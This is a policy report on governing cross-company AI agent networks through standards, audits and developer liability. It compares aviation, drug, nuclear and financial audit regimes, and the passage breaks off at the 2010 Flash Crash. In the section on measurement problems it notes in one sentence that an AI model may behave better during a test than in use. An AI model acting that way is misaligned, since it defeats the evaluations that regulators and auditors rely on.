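# Regulating AI agent networks through standards, audits and developer liability

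## Agent networks and the legal tools for governing them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with limited human supervision. An agent network is a group of AI agents that pass instructions, data or tasks to one another, within one company or across several. Programmers already use small networks to write code, and some businesses use them to route customer queries. Three legal tools for governing the companies that build these networks are technical standards, outside audits and liability for harm. Lawmakers and courts developed all three for older industries and are now deciding how far to extend them to AI.

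Most current agents run on a large language model, as chatbots do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, describes a loop of three steps. The model plans how to make progress, the software around it carries out an action such as running code or querying a database, and the model observes the result before planning again. This loop lets an agent change its plan when a step fails, which a chatbot answering a single prompt cannot do.

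The agents in a small network can all come from one company. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, and later added a second agent as chief executive. Results improved in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, and it was clear whose agents had caused them.

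Suppose a retailer asks an agent from company X to restock its warehouse. X's agent is the orchestrating agent, which divides the task and chooses other agents to carry out the parts. It gives the purchasing to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z to place the order and pay. Passing a task or data from one agent to another is called a handoff. Y's agent gives the quantity in cartons, Z's agent reads the number as pallets, and the retailer pays for fifty times the goods it wanted. All three agents might have passed their own makers' tests. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, uses a similar chain to argue that emerging AI liability rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer.

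How much anyone can do about such a failure depends on which company boundaries the handoffs cross. An organisation that runs every agent in a network can log, change or stop any of them. When several organisations deploy agents on a shared platform, a contract or the platform's terms can bind them all, but none can inspect or change another's agent. On the open internet, Reid and colleagues note, a link between agents may have no governance at all. The retailer's chain could arise in either cross-company setting, and it forms while the software is already working on the task.

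Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations own many agents but rarely connect them by design. Coding tools are an exception, since they start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. In customer service, a router agent may pass a query to a specialist agent, usually with the full context attached, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The consultations covered only a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, but they suggest that anyone drafting rules for cross-company networks now is doing so before such networks are common.

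### Standards, audits and liability

A standard is a published technical or organizational specification for checking a product or a company. It works before harm occurs by specifying what a builder should do. For example, it might say that a purchasing agent must ask a person before spending more than a set sum. Compliance may be voluntary or required by law. In an audit, a party other than the builder checks a product or company against stated criteria and issues a signed finding. Audits can take place before release, at intervals afterwards, or following an incident. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A court imposes it after the harm occurs, but the prospect of paying can change what a developer does long before then.

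Each of these tools depends on the others. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) stress that auditors need meaningful standards to check against, and that companies need strong incentives to comply with them. They also argue that a credible audit helps a company show in advance that it took reasonable care, while it is unclear exactly what courts will expect. However, no court is bound to accept an audit as proof of care. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against AI risks, so they have a professional interest in the demand for audits.

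An evaluation measures what a model or agent can do or tends to do. If company Y runs a thousand simulated purchases and counts how often its agent gets the quantity wrong, that is an evaluation. It is still an evaluation if Y hires a laboratory to do the counting, though people often use "audit" loosely for any test by an outsider. An auditor would also check whether Y tested the version that customers use, whether it left out bad results, and whether its staff followed the company's own release rules. These checks require access to records and people. A system is auditable if its records and the access provided let an outsider establish what it did and whether its builder kept the rules.

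A certificate attests that a product or company met a standard, typically for a fixed period. A buyer who sees it learns the result but little of the evidence. The fixed period is a weakness for AI systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep altering models and the software around them, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as lapsed once an assumption fails. In the retailer's chain, an update to Z's agent could invalidate a finding about how well Y's agent works with it, even though Y had changed nothing.

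Audits also differ in how much auditors must trust the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and place the best current practice at the first, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Forms of liability

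The dominant form of liability is negligence, under which a party pays for harm only if it took less care than the law required. In *Liability for Accidents*, Steven Shavell (2008) contrasts it with strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Legal systems reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. If Z released a payment agent without a spending limit, a court applying negligence would ask whether a reasonable developer would have added one. Under strict liability, the court would need to establish only that Z's agent caused the loss and how large it was.

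The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects how much risky activity takes place. A developer that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer agents. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too. Shavell's analysis implies that this difference matters most where the expected harm remains large even after everyone has taken proper care.

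Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm that the defect causes. The dispute is about the product's condition, so the victim has to identify a product and a defect in it. This is difficult in the warehouse example, because nothing is wrong with the number "40" until another agent attaches the wrong unit to it.

Under employer's liability, an employer pays for harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, and they use "agent" in an older sense, for a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. One economic reason for such rules is that the person who causes the harm often cannot pay for it, while someone with control over that person can. An AI agent is an extreme case because it owns nothing. But the analogy only works if a principal authorized the act,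 and with three companies in the chain, several could be that principal.

### When to regulate and when to rely on liability

Liability and safety regulation, which in this field mostly means mandatory standards and audits, are partial substitutes. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations for choosing between them: who understands the risk better, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape suit, and what each system costs to administer. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that creates the danger, which makes sense if that party understands the danger better than an official could. Liability also has an advantage on administrative cost, because courts act only after harm has happened, whereas inspectors have to be paid regardless. Disputes are expensive, however, and Shavell cites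 estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

These considerations partly explain current law. A man who fells a tree onto his neighbour's garage knew more about the tree than any regulator, is easy to identify, and can probably pay for the damage. By contrast, governments heavily regulate nuclear power and widely used drugs, where the losses from accidents or harmful side effects can exceed a company's assets and victims may struggle to trace an illness to its source.

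In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the argument takes mathematical form. A party chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min{*h*, *y*}

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, *q* is the chance of a suit if harm occurs, *h* is the harm and *y* is the party's assets. Society would want it to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*. The two expressions coincide only when suit is certain and assets cover the harm; otherwise the party spends too little. Regulation has its own defect in the model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each party is and so sets one standard for all, too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

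Shavell worked through an example in which parties could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, liability alone did better than the best uniform standard, and liability combined with a lower standard did better still. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of suit, regulation did best, and adding liability did not improve on it. The example is theoretical and leaves out administrative costs, but it shows the need to find out what assets the parties have and how likely they are to be sued.

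For a developer deciding on a single precaution, the model reduces to a simple test. A developer that responds only to liability buys a precaution of cost *B* when

*B* < *q* × *p* × min(*L*, *A*)

Here *p* is the chance of harm that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss, *A* is the developer's assets, and *q* is the chance that someone traces the harm to the developer and a claim against it succeeds. Suppose a developer with $200 million in assets could take a precaution that costs $1.5 million and removes a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The precaution would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so society would gain from it.

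| Situation | *q* | Loss that counts | Expected liability removed | Does the developer buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most claims fail | 0.3 | $200m | $0.6m | No |
| Every claim succeeds | 1 | $200m | $2m | Yes |
| Most claims fail, with full insurance priced to risk | 0.3 | $1bn | $3m | Yes |

If the developer is insured for the full $1 billion, taking the precaution lowers its premium by $3 million. The insurer can offer that reduction only if it can check that the precaution is in place, which is one use for an audit. Shavell notes that when insurers cannot observe care, they typically sell only partial cover and policyholders take less care than they should. A developer worth $200 million also has little reason to buy $1 billion of cover voluntarily, because it would be paying premiums for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. The $3 million reduction therefore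 depends on an outside requirement to insure in full.

Larger damages would not give the uninsured developer a stronger incentive to take the precaution. The standard economic remedy for injurers who sometimes escape liability is to multiply damages by 1/*q*, which here would mean an award of about $3.3 billion. But the developer can still lose only $200 million, so its expected liability stays at $0.6 million. A mandatory standard avoids this problem by requiring the precaution directly, if the regulator knows which precaution to require.

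The test fits strict liability most closely. Under negligence the incentive can be stronger, because a developer that takes due care may owe no damages, but only if the court can determine what due care would have been. The test also leaves out reputation, which may well influence a developer that sells to cautious businesses.

### Unchosen delegation and divided records

All three tools are harder to apply to networks that form across companies, because agents can delegate to one another without any person choosing the arrangement. In the warehouse example, no one at X picked Y, and no one at the retailer had heard of Z. Srinivasan treats the combination as a run-time decision that belongs to no human. Testers who apply a standard before release can examine each agent but not the combination, which does not exist yet, and Reid and colleagues argue that a network's failures need not break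 down into failures of its members. Auditors have the same difficulty deciding what to examine. Courts are used to cases in which a manufacturer selected its components or an employer hired its staff.

X could have prevented the loss by confining its agent to an approved list of partners, but it chose to sell an agent that picks its own. The tightly limited customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues describe show that businesses do accept such restrictions, even though they reduce flexibility. The doctrines on shared harm would determine how much of the blame should follow from X's earlier design choice.

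The other difficulty is that different companies hold the records. X has the retailer's request, Y has a message about cartons, Z has a payment for pallets, and the retailer sees only the bill. Srinivasan describes exchanges between agents as typically opaque and unlogged, though she cites no survey of deployed systems. Reid and colleagues are more cautious. They say an investigator may have to reconstruct the chain afterwards, depending on how companies design their logs, and that some failures have no single faulty link. An audit of X would not cover Y's records. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover companies that develop the most capable models, but not those that only deploy or integrate them.

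In the incentive test, divided records mean a low *q*, the chance that a claim succeeds. The uninsured developer with $200 million buys its $1.5 million precaution only if *q* exceeds 0.75. Standards for identifying agents and logging handoffs would therefore have to raise *q* from 0.3 to more than 0.75 before liability alone led that developer to buy the precaution.

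## How aircraft, medicines and nuclear power came to be regulated, 1930s to 2020

Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors all need government approval before use, and proposals for regulating AI often borrow from their rules. Governments wrote many of the aircraft rules in response to crashes and many of the drug rules in response to poisonings. But Congress wrote the main nuclear rules before any commercial reactor had had a serious accident.

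### Aircraft

The US government has certified aircraft designs since the late 1920s, but two crashes in the 1930s changed how it investigated accidents. In 1931 an airliner's wooden wing broke up over Kansas, and the crash killed the football coach Knute Rockne and seven other people. Public anger pushed the Department of Commerce to publish its accident findings, which it had kept confidential. In 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed Bronson Cutting, a US senator. The department blamed the airline, but the department itself ran the radio beacons that pilots relied on. In 1938 Congress created an Air Safety Board to investigate crashes independently.

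Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The certificate covers the design; the factory and each finished aircraft need separate approvals. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes a process of up to eight phases, in which the manufacturer must show that the design complies with the federal airworthiness standards for large aircraft. The evidence includes engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights.

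Under FAA guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Engineers can estimate such rates because they have decades of data on how often sensors, pumps and computers break.

Aircraft must also carry recorders. Several Comet jets broke up in flight in 1953 and 1954, and investigators struggled to establish why. David Warren, an Australian scientist who worked on the problem, proposed a device that would survive a crash and preserve the last minutes of the flight. From 1958, US rules required data recorders on high-flying airliners. Early models scratched five measurements into metal foil. An airliner built for a US carrier since 2002 must record at least 88 measurements and keep the last 25 hours of data. The rules set the accuracy and sampling rate of each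 measurement, so investigators can compare records from different manufacturers' aircraft.

The National Transportation Safety Board took over from earlier investigators in 1967 and has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. US law bars courts from using the board's accident reports in suits for damages, so claimants must prove their case from the underlying evidence. Keeping investigations separate from lawsuits gives engineers and pilots less reason to hide mistakes from investigators.

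Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight, up to a fixed sum. Since the end of 2024, that sum has been 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or about $200,000. Above it, the airline can avoid paying only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely at fault. An airline that pays may try to recover the money from the manufacturer or a supplier. A bereaved family can therefore claim from the airline without first working out which of several companies failed.

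### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to private organisations, and in 2009 the agency set up a program to standardise its supervision of them, as Aviation & Airport Development Law's *DOT Inspector General Finds Challenges in Achievement of FAA's Safety Mission* (2019) explains. Under this program, Boeing pays the employees who check parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. Shavell's information argument supports this arrangement because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, but they also work for the company that wants the certificate.

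In March 2017 the FAA approved the first 737 MAX by amending the certificate it had issued for the original 737 in 1967. The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which its wings met the air. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

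In October 2018 a mechanic replaced one of these sensors on a MAX belonging to Lion Air, an Indonesian airline. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving, which saved the flight. After landing, the captain logged several warnings but did not mention cutting the power, so the crew that took over the next day lacked information that could have helped them. On that flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

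On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The two crashes killed 346 people in total, and the MAX was grounded for 20 months, according to the Insurance Journal (2021).

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, blamed faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. They also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* noted that Republican members called the report partisan. However, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports much of the criticism. It found that Boeing's delegated staff were not adequately independent, and that the FAA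 did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The same auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so stricter compliance would not have been enough. More FAA engineers might have helped, but only if they had seen the full assessments. Brundage and colleagues see a similar weakness in current AI audits.

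Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 by, among other things, requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and giving the FAA a say in which employees do delegated work. The inspector general's website still lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on how new technology in an existing aircraft model is certified. In 2024 the inspector general also found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective", as AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported. The FAA still delegates work because it would need far more engineers to do all of it itself.

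### Medicines

A 1906 federal law let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them before they went on sale. Penalties were small. According to Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, government chemists tested a popular "snake oil" liniment in 1916 and found it was mostly mineral oil, and the seller paid a $20 fine.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required a safety test, and officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that the product contained alcohol. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

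The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had held up its approval in the United States because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The disaster led Congress in 1962 to start requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs work. Congress also ended a rule that let a drug go on sale by default if the FDA did not object in time.

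A company now tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals first, and needs the FDA's clearance before giving it to people. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the stages that follow. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, usually a few dozen volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients, and a phase III trial may enrol thousands. The company then submits the results and manufacturing data to the FDA, which decides whether to approve the drug for sale.

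The FDA sees trials while they are under way, so a company cannot easily run ten and report only the best one. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the system's cost comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision. They also note that pharmaceutical companies make much of their profit from new products, so even a successful company wants the regulator to trust it when it next applies for approval.

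Phase III trials are too small to detect very rare side effects, so monitoring continues after approval. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days of learning about them, while doctors' reports are mostly voluntary. The FDA can change a drug's label, require further studies or withdraw the drug. Follow-up is much weaker than the checks before sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

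Injured patients generally have to sue the manufacturer, and regulatory approval does not always shield the company from these lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label did not bar a patient from suing over an inadequate warning. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had held that approval of a high-risk medical device barred many state-law claims, because the device statute has a clause overriding state requirements. An approval law for AI would have to settle whether approval bars lawsuits, and developers would have good reason to lobby for the device rule.

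### Nuclear power

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors if they obtained a licence. The companies hesitated because nobody knew how large the damages from an accident might be. A government study in 1957 estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, but private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September to guarantee the public some compensation and limit the companies' liability.

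The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants. An applicant submits a safety analysis that describes the site and shows how the plant would respond to a set of hypothetical accidents, such as a break in a main cooling pipe. NRC staff and a separate committee of experts both review the analysis. Once a plant is running, the operator must notify the NRC of serious events within hours and file a detailed report within 60 days. NRC inspectors work full time at each plant. The NRC's predecessor both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress separated the two jobs in 1974.

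Compensation for the public comes in layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025:

1. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium is about $1.5 million a year per site.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Lawyers call these payments retrospective premiums, because operators owe them only after an accident.
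3. If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, each operator can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. Congress has committed itself to considering further relief if that money runs out.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total from the first two layers at $15.5 billion. The surcharge raises it to roughly $16.3 billion. For accidents of different sizes, the layers work as follows.

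| Damage to the public | Paid by the site's insurer | Owed per reactor, across all 95 | Left for Congress to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $2 billion | $500 million | about $16 million | nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | about $166 million | about $3.7 billion |

Operators pay their share in annual instalments, and the maximum rises with inflation every five years, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that liability is limited to the insurance available, so the operator owes nothing beyond that amount. Victims of a very large accident would depend on Congress for compensation above the limit.

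The law also concentrates responsibility on the operator. If a faulty valve causes an accident, American victims can sue the company that made the valve, but the operator's cover pays on behalf of anyone who is liable, an arrangement lawyers call economic channeling. Many other countries go further and make the operator the only party that victims can sue, whoever was at fault. In both systems, victims can find someone able to pay without first tracing the failure through a chain of suppliers. For the most serious accidents, US operators must also give up several legal defences, which brings their liability close to strict liability.

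The scheme's largest American test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million of private cover then available. The shared layer has never paid out, so nobody knows how smoothly it would work.

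Channeling raises *q*, the chance that a claim succeeds, in the earlier incentive test. But sharing the cost reduces what the operator at fault loses. In a $10 billion accident, a company whose only reactor melted down would owe $100 million to the shared layer, the same as a company whose only reactor ran perfectly. The operator at fault has stronger reasons to take care because it could lose its plant and licence and have to pay for the cleanup, for which the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance. Price-Anderson is therefore mainly a way to pay victims, and regulators rely on licensing and inspection to prevent accidents. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that some experts now suggest Price-Anderson as a model for AI insurance.

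### Whether approval before use suits AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the most capable AI models. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on safety experiments. The report cites the FDA and FAA as agencies that use this approach successfully. Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, similarly argue that licences are common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

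One argument for approval is that companies must follow the rules to enter the market. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that pharmaceutical companies comply for this reason, while large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business. Another argument is that companies should not be the only judges of their products' safety. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that drug companies have to test their products within a framework set by the FDA, while AI companies largely decide for themselves whether their systems are safe.

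Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. No company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some developers describe. This is Shavell's case for regulation when harm exceeds assets, and it is the strongest reason to consider approval for the most capable models. The argument is much weaker when the possible harm is small, as with a purchasing agent that might order too many cartons.

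Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug model would fit frontier AI today. Approval requires an identifiable product. A drug molecule is the same in the trial as in the pharmacy, but developers and customers can change an AI model after release in ways that affect its risks. If each change needed approval, the regulator would have an enormous backlog and urgent security fixes would have to wait. If only new models needed approval, a company could turn an approved model into something the regulator had never tested. This can happen even with aircraft. The FAA approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a much older design.

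Supporters of the aviation model answer that its rules have kept working through major changes in technology. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* observes that they took the industry from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. The FDA also has experience with software. According to *Certified Safe*, the agency had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024. Since 2022, US law has allowed a device maker to submit a plan for future changes with its application, and then to make those changes without seeking approval again. This works well for software with one narrow task, such as finding tumours in scans. A plan for a general-purpose agent would be much harder to write, because it would have to cover the likely changes and still give the regulator useful information.

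Deciding what to measure is also a problem. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to estimate its probability from a trial. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI has no comparable well-understood harms, and that testers tend to examine scenarios they have already imagined. They compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in use. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which favours strict controls, concedes that AI has no equivalent of the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each with its own required safeguards. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, asks who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough.

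Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug regulation also began without good measures. The requirement to prove effectiveness came more than half a century after the 1906 law, and trial methods improved along with the rules. Reporting duties and other lighter rules for AI could produce the knowledge an approval system would need. *Certified Safe* likewise recommends several preparatory steps before regulators apply approval to frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that, with this gradual approach, a severe accident could happen before approval is in place, and some harms may be hard to reverse.

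The Cato Institute also warns that companies could capture the regulator and that politicians could use the power to refuse approval to punish companies they disliked. But it considers the White House's current approach worse in some respects. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release and ruled out mandatory licensing, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The Cato Institute argues that the government nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw models, without published criteria or a clear way to appeal. Under an approval process set by statute, officials would at least have to give reasons. These objections concern the design of an approval system, and Congress could address much of them in the licensing bills now before it.

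The hardest objection to answer for agent networks is that it is often unclear who should be responsible. An airline operates its aircraft and a utility operates its reactor, but the companies that deploy AI models often didn't build them, and may lack the expertise and access to test them properly. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could at least find the developers of the largest models, because training requires huge data centres that others can observe. Small developers that adapt existing models would be harder to find, as would those abroad.

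Drug law deals with divided responsibility by making one company, the sponsor, submit the application and answer for it, even if another company discovered the molecule. A law on agent networks could similarly require the developer of the orchestrating agent to answer for the whole network. This would be practical where that developer chose the other agents in advance. In the warehouse example, however, X would have had to apply for approval of a chain that did not exist until its agent contacted Y's.

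Medicines have a version of this problem, because patients take combinations that no trial has tested. Regulators require studies of some likely interactions and leave much of the rest to doctors and pharmacists, who can see what else a patient is taking. No comparable profession checks which agents work together. Aviation's rules for shared airspace are a closer parallel, since they apply to every aircraft regardless of who built it. *Look to the Skies* describes how, when bad data disrupted radar and radio links across the United States in 2026, more than 3,500 airborne planes landed safely over four hours because controllers and pilots had fallback procedures. An agent network could have similar rules, such as requiring an agent to stop and ask a person when a message from another agent fails a basic check.

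Several other parts of these regimes would also work without a fixed design or prior approval. A flight recorder is useful even when the aircraft's software has changed since certification, and an independent investigator can examine a combination of systems that nobody tested together. Liability channeling requires a law that specifies who pays, but regulators do not have to predict how the failure will happen. For networks that form while the software is running, these measures look more practical than approving each network, which would happen too late or not at all.

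## Company audits and automated trading, 2002 to 2018

Finance is the closest precedent for agent networks. On stock markets, programs belonging to competing firms react to one another within milliseconds, and no regulator approves the combinations in advance. Finance also has long experience with auditors paid by the companies they audit, because the law requires public companies to hire an outside firm to audit their accounts.

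### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that its accounts left out. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from selling it other services, so losing Enron as a client over a strict audit could have cost Andersen more than the audit fee. A second large fraud soon emerged at WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

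The act gives separate duties to managers, auditors and directors. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and can go to prison for certifying one they know to be false. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls every year. These are routines that prevent or catch errors, such as a rule that whoever approves a supplier cannot also pay it. At larger companies, the auditor gives its own opinion on those controls.

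Auditors can no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years. The company still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors, not the managers, now hires and supervises it.

Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the files and question the staff who did the work. The most serious finding is that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, though the accounts may still be correct. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the PCAOB must then publish a final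 version.

The table gives the share of inspected audits with such findings at the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from Thomson Reuters, and the later figures come from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

| Inspection year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
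| Big Four audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Ho and Flook (2026) report that inspectors found faults in 5% of the audits they checked at Deloitte and at EY for 2025, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. The two next-largest firms still had rates in the 30s, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms*, and the PCAOB put the rate for all inspected firms at 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they checked in 2025.

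It is unclear how much of the Big Four's latest improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the probability that chance explains it at 1 in 14,000, but that calculation cannot distinguish better audits from gentler inspections or a different selection of audits. The article's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that this is speculation because the law keeps challenges to draft findings secret. Since the start of the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, and the board's budget was cut by 9%, according to Canadian Accountant. The Big Four's rate was already 12% in 2020, so 8% looks less extraordinary than the trend since 2022 suggests.

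Even a reliable inspection rate would be a limited measure. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the profession, cautions that the findings are not a full assessment of a firm's quality. The findings still give the public far more information than it has about the quality of AI audits, because no comparable inspector checks the auditors of AI developers.

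### How the rating agencies failed

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks bought thousands of mortgages, pooled them, and sold investors claims on the payments. Holders of the top claims got their money first, so they would lose only if a great many homeowners defaulted. The agencies gave most of these top claims a triple-A rating, the highest grade. Many investors could hold only highly rated bonds, so a bank needed the rating to sell the claims.

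The bank also chose and paid the agency. In the opinion piece *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl explains that if one agency doubted a triple-A rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the rating would lose the fee, and investors would probably get the same security anyway, rated by another agency. When house prices fell across the country, the ratings proved badly wrong. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

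Standard & Poor's did not settle with the US authorities over its ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis until 2015, when it agreed to pay $1.375 billion. Moody's settled for $864 million in 2017. The agencies had long defended themselves against investors by arguing that ratings were opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech. The SEC had officially recognised the main agencies, but this did not make their ratings reliable.

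Scholl expects the same from government-licensed private companies that check AI developers. If developers can choose among them, the checkers will compete on speed and price and apply the minimum standard. He adds that a person buying a building wants a strict fire code, whereas some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product because much of the harm would fall on others. Congress considered having someone other than the bank choose the rating agency, for example at random. Scholl points out that random assignment would also remove the competition that supporters of private AI checkers expect to improve checking methods.

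Company auditors are also paid by the companies they check, and Scholl notes that the auditor of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, was fined only $745,000. But auditors face inspections, a ban on most other business with the client, and a committee of directors who are expected to want accurate accounts. The rating agencies had much weaker versions of these protections before 2008. Who pays the auditor therefore matters less if someone else chooses the auditor and a public body inspects the work.

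### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Audits examine one company at a time. But in the Flash Crash, US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour, mainly because of how different firms' programs affected one another.

Prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when a fund manager decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), did not name the seller. Officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was Waddell & Reed.

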